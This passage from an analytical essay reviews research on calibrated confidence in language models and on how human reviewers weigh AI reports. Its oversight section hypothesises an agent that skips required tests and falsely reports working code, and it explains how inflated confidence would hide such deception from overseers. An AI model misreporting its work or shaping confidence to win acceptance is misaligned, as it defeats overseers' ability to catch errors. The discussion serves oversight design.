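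Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated forecasts. They had the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 write many paragraphs on the same topic. Another model summarized these, expressing how often each claim appeared as a statement of confidence, such as "I estimate with 75% confidence". They then trained Llama 2 to imitate the summaries. During reinforcement learning, a simulated reader used each new paragraph to answer a related question, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability that this reader gave to the right answer. A useless paragraph would leave that probability low, so the model couldn't get a high reward by giving up, as models trained on some of the rewards in the previous section did.

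The listener used in training was a pair of small models that imitated a larger model's forecasts, but Band and colleagues also tested human readers. People's forecasts were better calibrated with the trained model than with a version trained only to be factual, and about as accurate. The study measured forecasts rather than decisions, so the claim that better forecasts lead to better decisions rests on theory.

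Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, came closer to testing decisions. Their listener was a language model that read a trivia answer with the key words blanked out and decided whether to accept it, so it had to rely on how confident the answer sounded. Training favored right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected. Right answers it rejected ranked lower, and wrong answers it accepted ranked lowest.

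Five people then accepted or rejected answers from the model before and after this training. They accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one, while the number of right answers they accepted hardly changed (31 and 30). About 52% of their decisions were correct with the original model and 69% with the trained one. Their decisions improved, but the sample is tiny, and some of the improvement may come from the trained model declining to answer more often. In the automated tests, it declined to answer 25% of questions, up from under 1% before training.

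Both studies left out the reader's own opinion, which creates the weighting problem. Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues excluded questions to which people knew the answer. A reviewer who has an opinion may give it too much weight. If the simulated reader in training did the same, rewarding the model based on the reader's final forecast would teach the model to exaggerate.

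A successor, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026), keeps the listener but doesn't retrain the model. Several language models estimate how confident an answer sounds. Because readers interpret a word like "probably" differently, the method records a spread of interpretations instead of a single number. It then corrects the average against the model's past accuracy, looks up phrases that convey the corrected level, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. Calibration error fell by up to 58% on questions like those used to fit the correction. Language models stood in for the readers, so the figure doesn't show that people would decide better.

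Other recent methods do not use a listener. *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to attach a numerical confidence to each sentence of a long answer, which at least shows a reviewer which sentences to check. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trains a model with the reward Damani and colleagues used, which combines correctness and the Brier score. That reward depends only on the stated confidence and whether the answer is right, so sounding convincing does not increase it.

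### The objection from oversight

A reviewer's job is to catch the model's errors, including those that benefit the model, such as a false report that it finished a task. If training teaches the model to adjust its reports to win the reviewer's acceptance, the reviewer is less able to catch the errors that matter most.

Suppose an agent has skipped some of the required tests and wrongly reports that its code works. On an item as hard as those in the first example, the reviewer would be confident enough to overrule a report of 84% about 27% of the time. If the system raised that report to 99.96%, the reviewer would overrule it in about one case in 600.

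A deceptive agent could claim 99.96% confidence under any system. But if reports are supposed to be calibrated, an overseer can check that claim against outcomes. Only about one in 2,300 answers at that level should be wrong, so a handful of errors would expose the problem. Under the exaggerated scale, an agent that is 84% confident reports 99.96%. About 16% of those answers are wrong even when everything works as intended, so the overseer couldn't use errors at that level to detect deception.

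People adjust their stated confidence to gain influence even when no developer rewards them for it. In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues (2017) had two advisers compete to influence a client choosing between lotteries. The advisers' stated confidence depended on whether the client was currently following them and on how accurate they were compared with their rival. Neither fact is evidence about which lottery is better, so the client couldn't treat the advisers' confidence as a plain report of what they knew. The experiment doesn't show that language models behave this way, but training that rewards influence would give them a similar incentive.

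The listener-based methods have some protection against this. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues penalize accepted wrong answers most heavily, and Band and colleagues use a reward that rises only when the reader gives more probability to the truth. On questions with known answers, a model therefore gains nothing by making a wrong answer persuasive. The protection disappears when the developer can't check the answer and can reward only the listener's acceptance. Habits from training may also carry over to such questions. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' model learned to take an authoritative tone when it was right, once justifying its answer with "Pearl Harbor. Duh." If it describes its own conduct in that tone, a reviewer may find it just as convincing.

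Designing an AI around the reviewer's trust carries a related risk. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) models people as keeping their own answer when they are confident and otherwise following the AI with a probability that depends on their trust, which grows when the AI aligns with their judgment. A system optimized for such people could gain trust by agreeing with them on cases they would have decided the same way anyway, making them more likely to follow it when they are unsure. Whether this would help or harm their decisions depends on whether the AI is right in those unsure cases.

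### Correcting the reviewer instead

If the model keeps reporting calibrated confidence, the pair in the first example stays at 88.1% unless someone corrects the reviewer's weighting. A reviewer who multiplied the calibrated $z$ by 3.3 would make exactly the same decisions as one who gave equal weight to a report exaggerated by that factor. This reviewer would therefore also reach 91.0% and correct only 25 of the model's 100 errors. The advantage is that the overseer sets the weight and can reduce it, for example when an agent reports on its own conduct.

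People can learn to reinterpret an AI's confidence, at least in a simple setting. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged over 50 trials whether an AI's answer was right, and saw the correct result after each one. The only useful clue was the AI's stated confidence. In one group it was about right, in others it was too high or too low, and in the last it was reversed, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

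| AI's confidence | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well centered | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with the overconfident AI as with the well-centered one. The reversed scale was much harder, and 44% of the people given it never learned it. This matters for human-alignment because violations of it are partial reversals.

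But the task made learning easy. The AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer would have been right 97% of the time, far more often than language models' confidence usually allows. Participants also had no evidence of their own, so they learned what the AI's confidence meant without having to weigh it against their own opinion. People with equality bias do that weighing badly even when they get feedback on every trial.

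The result also suggests that exaggeration wouldn't work for long. Reviewers who get feedback would learn to discount an inflated confidence of 99.96%, and the developer would then have to inflate the reports further. Exaggeration might also raise reviewers' own confidence, which Li and colleagues found moves toward the AI's. Under the equal-addition rule, this increase would partly cancel the effect of the exaggeration. It would also leave reviewers less able to tell when they are guessing.

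Overseers can also change the weighting through the display. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw a language model's uncertainty token by token agreed with it more often, and were more confident in their final answers, than people who saw it at another level of detail. The way a system presents uncertainty can therefore change how much influence the model has, so overseers should test a display as carefully as the number it shows. For some purposes, they could show the evidence without the model's verdict.

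Pay can also affect a reviewer's judgment. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) found that incentives that adapted during the work reduced over-reliance and improved the joint results, while fixed incentives led people to pursue the reward at the expense of good decisions. Reviewers can game a reward much as models can, so an organization that pays them for disagreeing with the AI may get more disagreement without better decisions.

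A track record is the most direct correction, since it shows how much weight each party deserves. It may not be enough, because the human pairs who saw a running score in the 2015 experiments still weighted each other too equally. The software could do the weighting instead. It would record the reviewer's answer and confidence before showing the model's. It would then combine the two with weights learned from checked items, as in the regression by Yáñez and colleagues, and display the result beside both original reports. The reviewer could still overrule the combined answer, and an auditor could later see what each party had reported. None of these studies tested such a system with reviewers. The system would need a steady supply of checked items, and new weights whenever the developer changed the model.
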